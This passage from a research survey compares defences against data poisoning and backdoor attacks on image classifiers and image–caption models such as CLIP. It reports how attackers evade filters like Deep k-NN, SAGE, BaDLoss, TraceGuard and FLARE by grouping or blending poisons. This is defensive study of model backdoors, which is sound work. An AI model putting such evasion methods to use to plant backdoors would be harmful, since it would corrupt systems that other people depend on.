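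The attacks work partly by putting poisons close together. A filter that flags isolated examples will miss a poison with five others next to it. Koh and colleagues also proved that grouping poisons need not reduce the attacker's influence. For common two-class linear classifiers, copies of just two poisons, one per class, can produce any model that many different poisons can. The proof assumes that the filter accepts a fixed, convex region for each class (a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points).

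This removes the assumption that a poison looks unusual on its own, but Koh and colleagues did not test Deep k-NN. Grouping poisons together is less likely to work against a label vote with a large k. The spam training set had 4,137 emails, so 3% is about 124 poisons. With a k of 2,000, that is far too few to decide the vote if most of the clean neighbours have the other label, though the poisons pass anyway if those neighbours share their label. The proof does not carry over to Deep k-NN, because the positions where a vote accepts the label "ship" need not form a convex region.

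### Backdoor images that blend in

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents two attacks that break a different assumption, that backdoor images form their own group in the features of a network trained on them. The attacks weaken the link between the pattern and the poison class in the training data, so the network also has to use the rest of the image. (The paper is a later version of the 2022 one on circumventing such defences mentioned in the discussion of backdoors.)

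With 150 poisons in CIFAR-10, the two attacks succeeded 76.5% and 97.5% of the time without a defence. Four filters (spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE and SCAn) removed between 0% and 13.3% of the poisons, and the attacks still succeeded at least 62% and 93% of the time. SPECTRE had removed at least 96% of the poisons in each of six older attacks.

Qi and colleagues also measured what an attacker gives up to evade detection. The table gives results for the weaker of their attacks at different degrees of suppression of the link between pattern and class.

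| Suppression | Attack success, no defence | Poisons removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| One third of the usual strength | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| Usual strength | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Three times the usual strength | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

At the usual strength, evasion lowers the attack's success rate by 12.5 percentage points when there is no defence but raises it by about 60 points against SPECTRE, so it is well worthwhile for the attacker. The attacker must also limit the number of poisoned images, because the attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000. Even with 150, the poisoned and clean images did not mix completely.

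Deep k-NN, which Qi and colleagues did not include among the four filters, does not rely on backdoor images forming their own group. Most of these poisons have false labels, so in features learned without labels they may still lie among images of their true class and fail the vote. But in the poisoned network's features, they mix with clean images of the poison class and should pass.

### What a defender can change

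A defender can keep the extractor secret. Han and colleagues rely partly on this for SAGE, which compares each image with a few that someone has already identified as clean or poisoned. They trained its extractor on CIFAR-100, a separate image collection, so an attacker without the weights cannot calculate its similarity scores directly. Training took only about 30 minutes, and filtering 50,000 images took four minutes. They did not test SAGE against an attacker who tries to evade it.

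Koh and colleagues found some evidence that it helps to train the classifier in a way the attacker did not expect. When the defender did this, the filter based on the model's errors greatly reduced the damage, but the attacks stayed effective against the other four filters.

For Deep k-NN, however, a secret extractor can backfire. A poison with frog-like features in the victim's network may still have ship-like features in the secret extractor, so it passes the vote and affects the victim's network. It seems safer to use the same secret extractor for the filter and the final classifier, because a poison that gets close to the target then also has neighbours whose labels differ from its own. The first convex polytope experiments used nearly this arrangement, and the vote found every poison, but those poisons were not designed to evade it.

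If the defender held votes in several layers, a poison would need suitable neighbours in each. But convex polytope poisons came close to the target only in the last two layers, so they would probably pass most of the earlier votes. The defender would therefore have to remove every image that fails in any layer, which could discard a lot of clean data. If four layers each wrongly rejected a different 4.3% of the clean images, the defender would lose 17% of them. FLARE, a backdoor filter that combines all hidden layers, shows how much this can reduce accuracy, although it uses clustering instead of a label vote. In tests by Han and colleagues, it cut the success of four clean-label backdoor attacks to between 4.5% and 10.2%, but accuracy fell from about 95% to between 46% and 55%.

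Using several values of k takes little extra computation, because one search for the largest neighbourhood also finds the smaller ones. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a filter that flags an example if the leading label changes when the neighbourhood doubles in size. Suppose 25 tightly grouped poisons labelled "ship" lie among frogs. A poison's 30 nearest neighbours are then the other 24 poisons and six frogs, and its 60 nearest are the same 24 poisons and 36 frogs. The leading label changes from "ship" to "frog", so the filter flags the poison. With neighbourhoods of 50 and 100, "frog" leads both times and the filter misses the poison, but an ordinary label vote catches it. Neither method helps if the poison's neighbours really are clean ships.

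The defender can also add a different kind of test, such as EPIC, which looks for examples whose gradients are isolated within their class. Yang and colleagues argue that to evade EPIC, an attacker would have to make the effective poisons form groups throughout training. They expect this to take a great deal of computation and perhaps weaken the attack, but they did not test it. The drawback of EPIC is that it discards a large amount of data.

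EPIC may not be the best partner for Deep k-NN, because grouping helps poisons evade both. Han and colleagues expect that an attacker could evade SAGE by making the poisons less alike, but scattered poisons cannot vote for one another in Deep k-NN. Even so, poisons that differ from each other and still lie within their own class might pass both tests. Adding filters also does not guarantee more protection. When Koh and colleagues tested one of their attacks, two of the five filters contributed almost nothing.

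### A fair test of Deep k-NN

No one seems to have published an experiment with poisons designed to pass Deep k-NN's vote. Peri and colleagues cite work by Sitawarin and Wagner in which the attacker knows the training set and k, but that work concerns a similar method that checks predictions at test time. Peri and colleagues call for adaptive attacks when they discuss the limits of their defence.

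Han and colleagues suggest testing SAGE by adding a penalty for detectability to Bullseye Polytope or gradient matching, then measuring how much effectiveness the attack loses. Researchers could test Deep k-NN the same way. The neighbours' votes change in whole steps, which makes them awkward to optimise against, but this should not count as protection. Peri and colleagues note that many defences against altered test inputs relied on a similar obstacle and failed once attackers used smooth approximations.

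A fair experiment would fix k, the extractor, ε and the number of poisons in advance, then vary how much weight the attacker gives to evasion. The main result would be a curve of the attack success rate after filtering and retraining, like the one Qi and colleagues measured for SPECTRE. The experiment should cover frozen extractors and from-scratch training, attackers who know φ and attackers who don't, and both overlapping and easily separated pairs of classes.

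It should also count attacks that fail without a defence, and include the random-removal control described earlier. Twenty trials per setting would be too few, because even if no attack succeeded, the true success rate could still be about 14%. After 100 trials without a success, it could be about 3%.

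## What happens when several kinds of attack are mixed in one dataset?

The experiments described so far each used one kind of attack. A dataset scraped from the web could contain poison from several independent attackers, along with ordinary labelling mistakes, and the defender would have to filter all of it with the same settings.

Settings that suit one attack may be wrong for another. Detecting ten poisons around a target requires a much smaller k than detecting 500 backdoor images that form their own cluster. Spectral signatures requires an upper limit on the number of poisons as an input, which is hard to estimate for one attack and harder for several. A method that looks for a single class that stands out can fail if most classes contain poisons.

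### A worked mixture

The following is a calculation, not an experiment. Suppose CIFAR-10's training set contains:

- ten collision poisons with the label "ship", packed tightly around a target frog
- 500 backdoor images, which show trucks with a planted pattern and have the false label "deer"
- random errors in 5% of the remaining labels (about 2,500 images), with all nine wrong labels equally likely

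The feature extractor is frozen, was never trained on these labels and separates the classes well. In the worst case for the defender, each poison's nearest neighbours are the other poisons in its group, followed by ordinary images of the surrounding class, which is frogs for the collision poisons and trucks for the backdoor images. The table gives the average votes.

| k | Collision poisons (ship to frog) | Backdoor images (deer to truck) | Random label errors |
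|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 0, stay | 1 to 0, stay | about 99% go |
| 10 | 9 to 1, stay | 10 to 0, stay | go |
| 50 | 9 to 39, go | 50 to 0, stay | go |
| 500 | 12 to 466, go | 499 to 1, stay | go |
| 1,500 | 17 to 1,416, go | 505 to 951, go | go |
| 5,000 | 37 to 4,741, go | 524 to 4,275, go | go |

At k = 50, the filter removes all the collision poisons and nearly all the random errors, but it leaves every backdoor image in the dataset. The largest group of poisons determines how large k has to be.

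If the backdoor images really showed deer, the vote would keep them at every k in the table, as with other clean-label backdoors.

The random errors are easy to remove, but they make the other poisons slightly harder to detect. Without them, k = 19 is enough for the ten collision poisons, because ten frogs outnumber nine ships. With them, there is a 40% chance that at least one of those ten frogs has a wrong label, and one wrong label produces a tie. At k = 25, the chance that the poisons survive is below one in a thousand. For the backdoor images, the random errors raise the smallest k that works from 999 to about 1,028.

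In this balanced dataset, k = 5,000 removes all three groups, but if one class is rare, there may be no single k that does. Suppose there are only 200 frogs, and ships are the nearest other class. The collision poisons then fail the vote only if k is between about 20 and 400. With a larger k, the neighbourhood includes so many ordinary ships that "ship" becomes the most common label, and the filter keeps the poisons and deletes the clean frogs. The backdoor images need a k of at least 1,028, so no single k removes both groups. Running the vote twice, at k = 50 and k = 1,100, would catch both but would still delete the clean frogs. Copying the rare images, as Peri and colleagues suggest, would solve the problem in this example.

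The calculation also assumes that one attack does not change the features of another attack's poisoned samples. This holds for a frozen feature extractor trained on other data, but not for a network trained on the whole mixture.

### How many backdoors can one model learn?

A single model can learn at least ten kinds of attack at once. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with ten different patterns, using 500 images for each, all with false labels. The attacks succeeded 98.5% of the time on average when they shared one poison class, and 86.4% when the false labels were random. With only ten images per pattern and a shared poison class, the average fell to 33%.

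The attacks coexisted because their poisoned samples were all in the data together. When the network learned the patterns one after another, later ones overwrote earlier ones. The success rate of a single-pixel pattern fell from 92% to 41% after the network learned the next pattern, and to 2% after it learned another.

Li and colleagues plotted the features of the poisoned networks and found that different patterns formed separate clusters, except when each image's false label depended on its true class. If ten clusters of 500 images share a label and lie next to one another, they contain 5,000 images, as many as a whole class, so the label vote may keep them all even at k = 5,000.

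### Seven attacks against six defences

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, tested existing defences on datasets that mix several attacks. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) had already tried models with two and three backdoors, though Alex and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that evaluated several at once. The 2022 method inspects trained models and does not filter data. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) also assumes an attacker who plants several patterns in one dataset.

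Alex and colleagues combined seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes of unequal size. Each attack had its own poison class, and no image carried more than one pattern. On CIFAR-10, each attack used between 25 and 1,500 images, and together they used about 8% of the data. Only the attack that adds faint stripes left the labels correct.

The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10. The second-to-last column is for the mixture after spectral signatures, the best of the existing defences that left a usable model. The last column is for the mixture after BaDLoss, which Alex and colleagues propose.

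| Pattern | Alone | In the mixture | Spectral signatures | BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 92.9% | 91.6% | 91.5% | 1.7% |
| Single pixel | 67.1% | 35.0% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Random-noise overlay | 100.0% | 99.3% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Dimple overlay | 99.9% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 4.3% |
| Stripes, correct labels | 18.9% | 45.4% | 31.5% | 33.5% |
| Narcissus | 75.6% | 99.9% | 94.7% | 7.8% |
| Frequency pattern | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
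| Average | 79.2% | 81.1% | 46.4% | 8.0% |

Without a defence, the model learned most of the attacks about as well together as separately, and its accuracy on clean images was still 91.8%. On GTSRB, the attacks' average success rate was 89.2% and accuracy was 97.1%.

Some attacks affected each other. On GTSRB, the single-pixel attack succeeded 1% of the time alone and 93% in the mixture. Alex and colleagues suggest that the patch, which sits in the same corner of the image, made the network more sensitive to that corner. But the single-pixel attack became weaker in the mixture on CIFAR-10, so this can't fully explain how the attacks interact.

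Five of the six existing defences left average success rates between 46% and 83% on CIFAR-10. The sixth, which looks for unnatural frequency patterns, reached 28.5% but removed so much data that accuracy fell to 9.8%, no better than guessing. On GTSRB, all six left averages between 74% and 89%. (The abstract gives averages of 64.48% and 84.28% for "other defenses", but those figures include the undefended model. The six defences alone average about 61.7% and 83.5%.)

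Comparing classes can fail when attacks are mixed, as it did with Neural Cleanse. For each class, this defence searches for the smallest change that makes the network put any image into that class, and it raises an alarm if one class needs a much smaller change than the median. When the frequency attack was used alone on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse reduced its success rate to 0.6%, but in the mixture the defence made no difference. Alex and colleagues point out that if enough classes contain a backdoor, the median also becomes small. This plausibly explains the failure on CIFAR-10, where seven of the ten classes contained a backdoor, but not on GTSRB, where only six of 43 did and the defence failed just as completely.

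The mixture also weakened spectral signatures, which cut the dimple overlay to 1.9% when that attack was alone but left it at 99.8% when the attacks were mixed. Each attack had its own poison class, so the filter never had to find two kinds of mislabelled poison in the same class. The more likely cause is that training on all the attacks changed how the network arranged its features. But interference between attacks sometimes helped the defender. A defence that removes the images the network learns fastest left Narcissus at 82% when it was alone and at 5% in the mixture.

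### How BaDLoss works

Some earlier methods assumed that a network learns backdoor images unusually fast, and others assumed that it learns them unusually slowly. Alex and colleagues found that both happen, depending on the pattern and the number of poisoned images. BaDLoss therefore looks for images that the network learns either unusually fast or unusually slowly.

The defender needs 250 images known to be clean, which join the training set. A network trains for 30 passes through the data, and after each pass t the program records the loss of every image, so that image i has a list of losses

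$$s_i = \bigl(\ell_i^{(1)}, \ell_i^{(2)}, \ldots, \ell_i^{(30)}\bigr).$$

(It skips passes in which the average loss suddenly jumps, as often happens with several attacks.) The score of an image is its average distance to the 50 most similar lists among the known clean images:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{g \in N_{50}(s_i)} \lVert s_i - g \rVert_2 .$$

The defender removes the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. This is also a nearest-neighbour method, but it compares learning histories instead of features, and it uses trusted examples as neighbours without taking a vote on their labels.

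BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate to 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on GTSRB. Accuracy fell by 3.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on GTSRB. The stripe attack still succeeded 33.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, and the frequency-pattern attack 49.3% of the time on GTSRB.

BaDLoss discards a lot of clean data. It removes 40% of CIFAR-10, or 20,000 images, and at most one in five of those can be a poison. Three of the rival defences removed only 15%, so the comparison isn't quite fair to them. Still, removing 40% of the images at random would probably not have stopped the attacks, because about 60% of the poisons would remain. Alex and colleagues also warn that BaDLoss may discard too many images from rare classes, and that an attacker could design poisons that the network learns at a normal pace.

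### What this says about Deep k-NN

Alex and colleagues did not test Deep k-NN, and the failures of the other defences don't show that it would fail, because none of the six compares an image's label with the labels of its neighbours. If the feature extractor was not trained on the poisoned dataset, one attack cannot change the features of another attack's poisons. It can only add votes, and in this mixture each attack's votes went to a different label. The vote should therefore detect poisons about as well in the mixture as it does for each attack separately.

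The nearest-neighbour vote may still not be good enough against a mixture of attacks. In the earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, the backdoor survived even though the vote removed nearly all the poisons. The vote would probably miss most of the striped images because their labels are correct. GTSRB would be harder than CIFAR-10 because a k large enough for the biggest group of poisons could be too large for the smallest classes. If the extractor were trained on the mixture, the vote could also become as erratic as the other defences.

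*Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter for datasets with several trigger patterns, which uses CLIP to recognise the pattern and the object in an image separately. In the paper's comparison, Deep k-NN had nearly perfect precision but a recall of only about 75–80%. An overall recall of 75% could mean that Deep k-NN found three quarters of each attack's poisons, or that it found all the poisons from three attacks and none from a fourth, which would leave the fourth backdoor intact.

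### How TraceGuard ranks image–caption pairs

*TraceGuard*, from September 2026, describes a filter for models that learn from images and captions. These data have no class labels to vote on, so the filter checks whether similar images have similar captions. It uses CLIP's frozen image and text encoders and doesn't train the model it protects.

The method starts from the idea that a few hundred poisons can only change a model if they push it in the same direction. They should therefore have something in common, such as a repeated phrase or a false link between two concepts. TraceGuard looks for traces of this with six measurements:

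1. how similar an example's caption is to the captions of its ten nearest images
2. how similar its image is to the images with the ten nearest captions
3. how much the result changes if one moves to image neighbours first and then to caption neighbours, or the other way round
4. how much similarity drops when the same neighbours are compared by caption instead of by image, or the reverse
5. how common the caption's most frequent phrase is in the whole dataset
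6. how much the first measurement rises if one phrase is deleted from the caption

With $e(y_i)$ for the text encoder's vector for caption i, scaled to length 1, and $N(i)$ for the ten nearest images, the first measurement is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j \in N(i)} e(y_i) \cdot e(y_j) .$$

If a picture of a dog has a caption about a banana, its nearest images are probably dogs with captions about dogs, so $S_i$ is low. $S_i$ is a softer version of the label vote because it depends on how similar the captions are, not on whether labels match.

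TraceGuard turns the measurements into five rankings of the whole dataset. One combines the two similarity measurements, one uses the third measurement alone, two pair the phrase-deletion test with another measurement, and the last uses each example's most suspicious result from all six measurements. Each example then gets a count $a_i$ from 0 to 5, the number of rankings in which it is in the top 10%.

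Next, the program picks the ranking whose top examples agree best with the other rankings and decides how much of it to treat as suspicious. For several fractions p of the dataset, from 1% to 70%, it calculates c, the average count in the top fraction minus the average count in the rest. It considers only fractions with c of at least 1 and chooses the one with the highest value of

$$p\,(c - 2) .$$

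Suppose c is 4.0 for the top 5%, 3.5 for the top 10% and 2.0 for the top 20%. The values are 0.10, 0.15 and 0, so the top 10% becomes the suspicious set.

The program then tries to improve this set. If a phrase is common among the suspicious examples but rare elsewhere, all examples with that phrase form an alternative set. If no phrases qualify, the program looks for a sharp drop in one of the measurements just below the top of a ranking. It removes the alternative with the largest c, or the original set if no alternative qualifies. It never merges sets, because that could add unrelated clean examples.

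On 19 attacks tested one at a time, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. The next best filter averaged 46.9% and 23.0%. After training on the filtered data, 13 of the 19 attacks had a success rate of at most 1%. TraceGuard removed 91% of ToxicTextCLIP's poisons, but that attack still worked as well as it did without filtering. Removing every poison would have stopped it.

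When run on clean data, TraceGuard still removed 5% to 10% of each single-source dataset and 20% of a mixture of sources. Its recall also depends heavily on the encoder. On the BadCLIP++ attack, recall was 100% with the standard version of CLIP and 1% with a closely related version.

An attacker who knows the method can sometimes evade it. Changing both images and wording reduced recall on BadCLIP++ to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without a defence from 87% to 8%. For another attack, spreading the poisoned samples over two phrasings reduced recall from 100% to 13% without weakening the attack.

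### Two and four attacks at once

The researchers tested three mixtures, each with 600 poisons in a dataset of 100,000 image–caption pairs. One contained 300 poisons each from Patch Backdoor and BadCLIP++. The other two added BadCLIP and ToxicTextCLIP, one with 150 poisons per attack and the other with unequal numbers. The table shows TraceGuard's recall when it removed 5% of each dataset.

| Mixture | Patch Backdoor | BadCLIP++ | BadCLIP | ToxicTextCLIP | All poisons |
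|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two attacks, equal | 4.67% | 100% | – | – | about 52% |
| Four attacks, equal | at least 90% | 0.67% | at least 90% | at least 90% | 70.17% |
| Four attacks, unequal | at least 90% | 0% | at least 90% | at least 90% | 85.50% |

In every mixture, TraceGuard missed almost all the poisons from one of the attacks. This is hard to see from the overall detection rate, especially in the last row, where 85.5% looks good. That rate is higher than in the row above mainly because BadCLIP++ contributed fewer poisons, which the figures imply was at most 87 of the 600.

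TraceGuard's overall recall was lowest with two attacks in the dataset, and the attack it missed there was one it caught in both larger mixtures. The TraceGuard paper concludes that the difficulty depends on what is in the mixture as well as the number of attacks.

Keeping only one final set is probably part of the reason, because a set built around one attack's shared features can leave out another's. But a single set can cover several attacks, since TraceGuard caught three together in both four-attack mixtures.

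The number of poisons per attack changed along with the mix of attacks, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. TraceGuard found all 300 BadCLIP++ poisons in one mixture but only one of 150 in another. A separate test suggests that the number of poisons explains the difference, or that the results are unstable. With BadCLIP++ as the only attack, TraceGuard missed every poison at all four rates tested between zero and 5%, although in the main comparison it had found all of about 300 poisons in a dataset of the same size.

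The mixture experiments measured only detection, not which attacks would still have worked after training. An attack would very likely still work if the filter missed nearly all of its poisons. Running the filter again on the remaining data might find the group it missed the first time, but judging by the results on clean datasets, each extra pass could remove another 5% to 20% of the data.

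## Which later methods also use neighbours, and what do they improve?

Later methods also compare each training example with its neighbours in feature space, but they differ in whether they compare class labels, count votes or use the last hidden layer. The method that finds the most triggerless poisons in the full CIFAR-10 training set also requires the most from the defender, who must already have found a few poisons.

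### SAGE: a few verified examples instead of labels

The label vote misses a poison whose neighbours are images of its own class. The SAGE filter of Han and colleagues can still detect it, because SAGE ignores class labels and relies on a small set G of images that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the default G has 22 images, with two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons.

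Let $z_i$ be the feature vector of image i, and let $g_j$ be 1 if the verified image j is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The score of image i is

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} g_j\, e^{\tau \cos(z_i, z_j)}}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau \cos(z_i, z_j)}} .$$

Here $\cos(z_i, z_j)$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is the poisons' share of the total weight. Similar images get far more weight than dissimilar ones, and τ controls how much more. SAGE removes every image with a score of at least 0.5.

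In an invented example, τ = 13 and the two verified poisons are altered ships. A hidden poison has a similarity of 0.9 to both of them, 0.5 to the two clean ships and 0.1 to the other 18 clean images. Each verified poison has a weight of about 120,600, each clean ship 665 and each of the other images 3.7, so the hidden poison scores 0.99 and the method removes it. An ordinary ship with a similarity of 0.5 to the poisons and 0.6 to the clean ships scores 0.21, so the method keeps it.

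Clean examples outnumber poisons ten to one in the verified set. An image that is equally similar to all 20 clean examples therefore has to be more similar to the two poisons by at least

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\tau} .$$

That is 0.18 for τ = 13 and 0.66 for τ = 3.5. The paper's appendix gives both values of τ for what seems to be the same feature extractor, so it is unclear how strict the tested filter was.

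The extractor learns τ together with its weights, from CIFAR-100. In each training step, the reference set is a group of 200 images, two per class. The extractor predicts the classes of 600 other images from their similarity to the reference images, using the same formula with class labels in place of $g_j$. This trains the extractor on the comparison it will make later. The reference set must cover the classes. When it had only 22 images for 100 classes, τ fell to zero. Every image would then score 2/22, and the filter would never remove anything.

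The clean half of the verified set needs the same coverage. If a defender draws 20 clean images at random from ten equal classes, an average of 1.2 classes will have none. Images from those classes have no close clean example to lower their score. With random drawing in the experiments, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images and needed about five verified poisons, instead of two, to reach a similar recall.

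### How well SAGE works

On CIFAR-10, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisons in all nine combinations of three triggerless attacks and three perturbation budgets. The label vote never found more than 219. SAGE removed 769 to 995 images in total, or 1.5% to 2% of the training set, and between a third and a half of them were clean. (The text says that balanced verified sets cost 180 to 220 clean images, but the main results imply 272 to 506.)

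The feature collision and Bullseye Polytope attacks never succeeded afterwards, and gradient matching succeeded in at most one trial out of 20. Retraining may explain part of the gradient matching result, because accuracy fell by about five percentage points, much as it did with Deep k-NN. Retraining didn't affect the recall figures, because Han and colleagues counted the poisons beforehand.

SAGE did less well elsewhere. On Tiny ImageNet it found 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons, and the number of successful attacks fell from six in 20 to two, which could be chance. Against the four clean-label backdoors it left these success rates:

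| Attack | No defence | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% |

The results are weaker for backdoors, even though they might seem easier to detect because every poison carries the same pattern as the two verified ones. A possible reason is that the extractor learned to recognise objects, so a patch or a faint overlay may hardly affect its output, whereas triggerless attacks like Bullseye Polytope are designed to change an image's features.

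The comparison with the label vote isn't quite fair, because Deep k-NN gets no verified poisons. The first two verified poisons are also hard to get. Professional inspectors did barely better than guessing on poisons of this kind, so a defender would probably need a forensic investigation after something had gone wrong. Two poisons from one attack may also do little to help find another attacker's poisons. Han and colleagues did not test the effect of mistakenly including a poison in the clean half of the verified set.

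*PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, 2026) starts from a target, an input that the defender already knows the model misclassified. It takes the training images of the class that the target was wrongly assigned to, divides their feature vectors into two clusters, and compares each cluster's centre with the target. The paper reports 99% precision and 95% recall against Bullseye Polytope. But the poisons are in the cluster nearer to the target according to the introduction, and in the further one according to the method section. The nearer cluster makes more sense for this attack, but the figures are hard to rely on when the rule is unclear.

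### Neighbourhood Class Comparison

Neighbourhood Class Comparison is the filter from *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* that takes the vote twice. If $M_n(i)$ is the most common label among the n nearest neighbours of example i, the method flags the example when

$$M_n(i) \ne M_{2n}(i) .$$

The example's own label plays no part. Suppose m poisons form a tight group among frogs. The poisons' label leads in the small neighbourhood and "frog" leads in the doubled one only if

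$$m - 1 < n < 2(m - 1) .$$

The defender therefore has to guess the group's size to within a factor of two. For the 25 poisons in the earlier example, n must be between 25 and 47. A label vote with k = 2n would remove all the same poisons, since "frog" is the most common label among those 2n neighbours and the poisons are not labelled "frog". The comparison mainly adds false alarms, because it also flags clean frogs near the group.

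The experiments used Beta Poisoning, an attack that lowers a classifier's overall accuracy. It blends real examples from one class and labels the blends as another, so the poisons gather near the centre of a class that doesn't match their label. Each test had two classes and a poison rate of 20%.

| Data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits 4 and 6) | 100% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (airplanes and ships) | 98% | 61.9% |
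| CIFAR-100 (preliminary test) | 95% | 39.3% |

On MNIST, the method removed about 83 clean examples for every 100 poisons. The paper suggests that many of these clean examples lie near the boundary between the classes, where the most common label among the neighbours can easily change as the neighbourhood grows.

A simpler test in the same paper flags an example if the average distance to its nearest neighbours is unusually short, whatever their labels. It did better, making no mistakes on MNIST or CIFAR-10. These results are best cases, because the researchers chose each method's settings for the highest accuracy, and a defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't do that. The distance test also depends on the poisons being packed more tightly than real examples ever are, which is likely with Beta Poisoning because it produces near-copies of a class average.

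### Class averages instead of votes

No choice of k works reliably once the poisons around a target outnumber the images of its true class. De Gaspari and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each image with the average of every class, so the test doesn't count the labels of nearby poisons as votes.

They also describe the images differently. Inside an image network, each layer produces a set of channels, which are grids of numbers that show where some pattern occurs in the picture. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel using its mean and variance. De Gaspari and colleagues record these two statistics for every channel at every such layer. With $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma_l^2(x)$ for the lists of means and variances of image x at layer l, and $\mu_l(c)$ and $\sigma_l^2(c)$ for the same statistics over all images labelled c, the distance from the image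 to the class is

$$d(x, c) = \sum_l \gamma_l \Bigl[ \beta\, D\bigl(\mu_l(x), \mu_l(c)\bigr) + (1-\beta)\, D\bigl(\sigma_l^2(x), \sigma_l^2(c)\bigr) \Bigr] ,$$

where D is one minus the cosine similarity, $\gamma_l$ is the weight of layer l, and β balances means against variances. The defence removes an image if the nearest class is not the one on its label.

A one-dimensional example shows what this gains. Suppose that 50 frogs lie at 0, 50 clean ships at 10, and 70 poisons labelled "ship" at 2. In a label vote, each poison has 69 other poisons against at most 50 frogs, so it stays. The average of everything labelled "ship" is

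$$\frac{50 \times 10 + 70 \times 2}{120} \approx 5.3 .$$

The class-average test removes a poison at 2 because it is closer to the frogs' average at 0 than to the ships' average at 5.3. But the poisons do shift the ships' average. If the poisons were at 4 instead, the ships' average would be 6.5 and they would pass, whereas they would fail if the average came from clean ships alone, which is 10. A large group of poisons can therefore still pass the test by shifting the average, but only if they are well away from the frogs' average.

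(Unlike the distance-to-centroid filter in the first experiments, this test keeps an unusual frog as long as every other class average is further away.)

This method did far better than Deep k-NN, which let through two thirds of the Bullseye Polytope attacks in the same tests. Averaged over four network designs, feature collision succeeded 2.9% of the time, Bullseye Polytope 4.2% and gradient matching 4.0%. Accuracy was 89.6%, the same as with clean data. When the extractor was trained on CINIC-10 instead, the attack success rates were 0%, 4.4% and 2.2%, respectively.

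But these results come from 30 targets and one pair of easily separated classes, always with an extractor that had never been trained on the poisons. The method does not yet handle training from scratch, which De Gaspari and colleagues leave to future work. A single average also describes a class poorly if its images fall into several distinct groups, as dogs of very different breeds might.

### Which layer to use

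De Gaspari and colleagues argue that every attack has to push an image's features towards the target's true class at all depths of the network. This seems too strong, because in the first experiments the convex polytope poisons were close to their target only in the last two layers. A late layer is still the natural choice for testing class membership, because the classes are most compact there.

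Backdoor images don't have to lie near another class, and the layer that separates them from clean images can be an earlier one. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared layers in a network trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, focusing on two kinds of false-label attack that earlier filters had mostly ignored. In an all-to-all attack, each patched image gets the label of the next class, so airplanes are labelled "automobile" and automobiles are labelled "bird". In an untargeted attack, each patched image gets a random label.

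With the all-to-all patch attack, the poisons were separate from clean images in shallow and middle layers but mixed with them in deeper ones. This is probably because the network needs both the pattern and the object to predict the label, and by the last layers it has grouped the images by label. When the pattern was a slight warping of the image, the poisons were not clearly separate from clean images in most layers.

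FLARE therefore combines all the hidden layers:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. In each channel, find the value that is least likely given the channel's usual mean and variance. This gives one number per channel, and the numbers from all layers form one long vector per image.
3. Compress the vectors and group the images by density. An image's density is one divided by a distance that depends on how far away its nearest neighbours are.
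4. If the clean images fall apart into separate classes, drop the last layer and group again, until most of the dataset forms one stable group.
5. Split the dataset into two clusters and remove the more stable one.

A cluster's stability is $\lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}}$, where $\lambda_{\text{start}}$ is the density at which the cluster first appears and $\lambda_{\text{end}}$ is the density at which it breaks up as the program tightens the limit on the distance between neighbours. Images that share a pattern should stay together over a wider range of densities than a mixed collection of clean images.

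Hou and colleagues tested 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images poisoned. FLARE found at least 95% of the poisons in 21 of them and 80.5% in the other, an untargeted warping attack. It never removed more than 0.3% of the clean images. Activation clustering, which uses only the last hidden layer, found less than 1% of the poisons in each of the 14 all-to-all and untargeted attacks, so combining layers, as FLARE does, helped in these tests. Training took 23 minutes, and extracting and clustering the features took another three.

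FLARE does less well at lower poison rates. Hou and colleagues found that its recall stayed close to 100% down to a rate of 2% in five of the attacks, but the severe loss of accuracy that Han and colleagues saw came at a rate of 1%. FLARE's last step may be the cause, since it always removes one of two clusters. If a group of clean images is the more stable cluster, FLARE deletes it and keeps the poisoned images.

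In the original experiments, when the researchers raised one threshold in the fourth step from 0.03 to 0.04, FLARE still found every poison in a clean-label attack, but the share of clean images removed rose from 0% to 34%. In another test, skipping the choice of layers raised that share to 20%. A defender has no known poisons on which to tune these settings.

FLARE also found 92% of the poisons in one of the attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to blend in with clean images. But that test again used a poison rate of 10%, or 5,000 images, and these attacks are much harder to detect when they use few poisons.

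### When the data have no class labels

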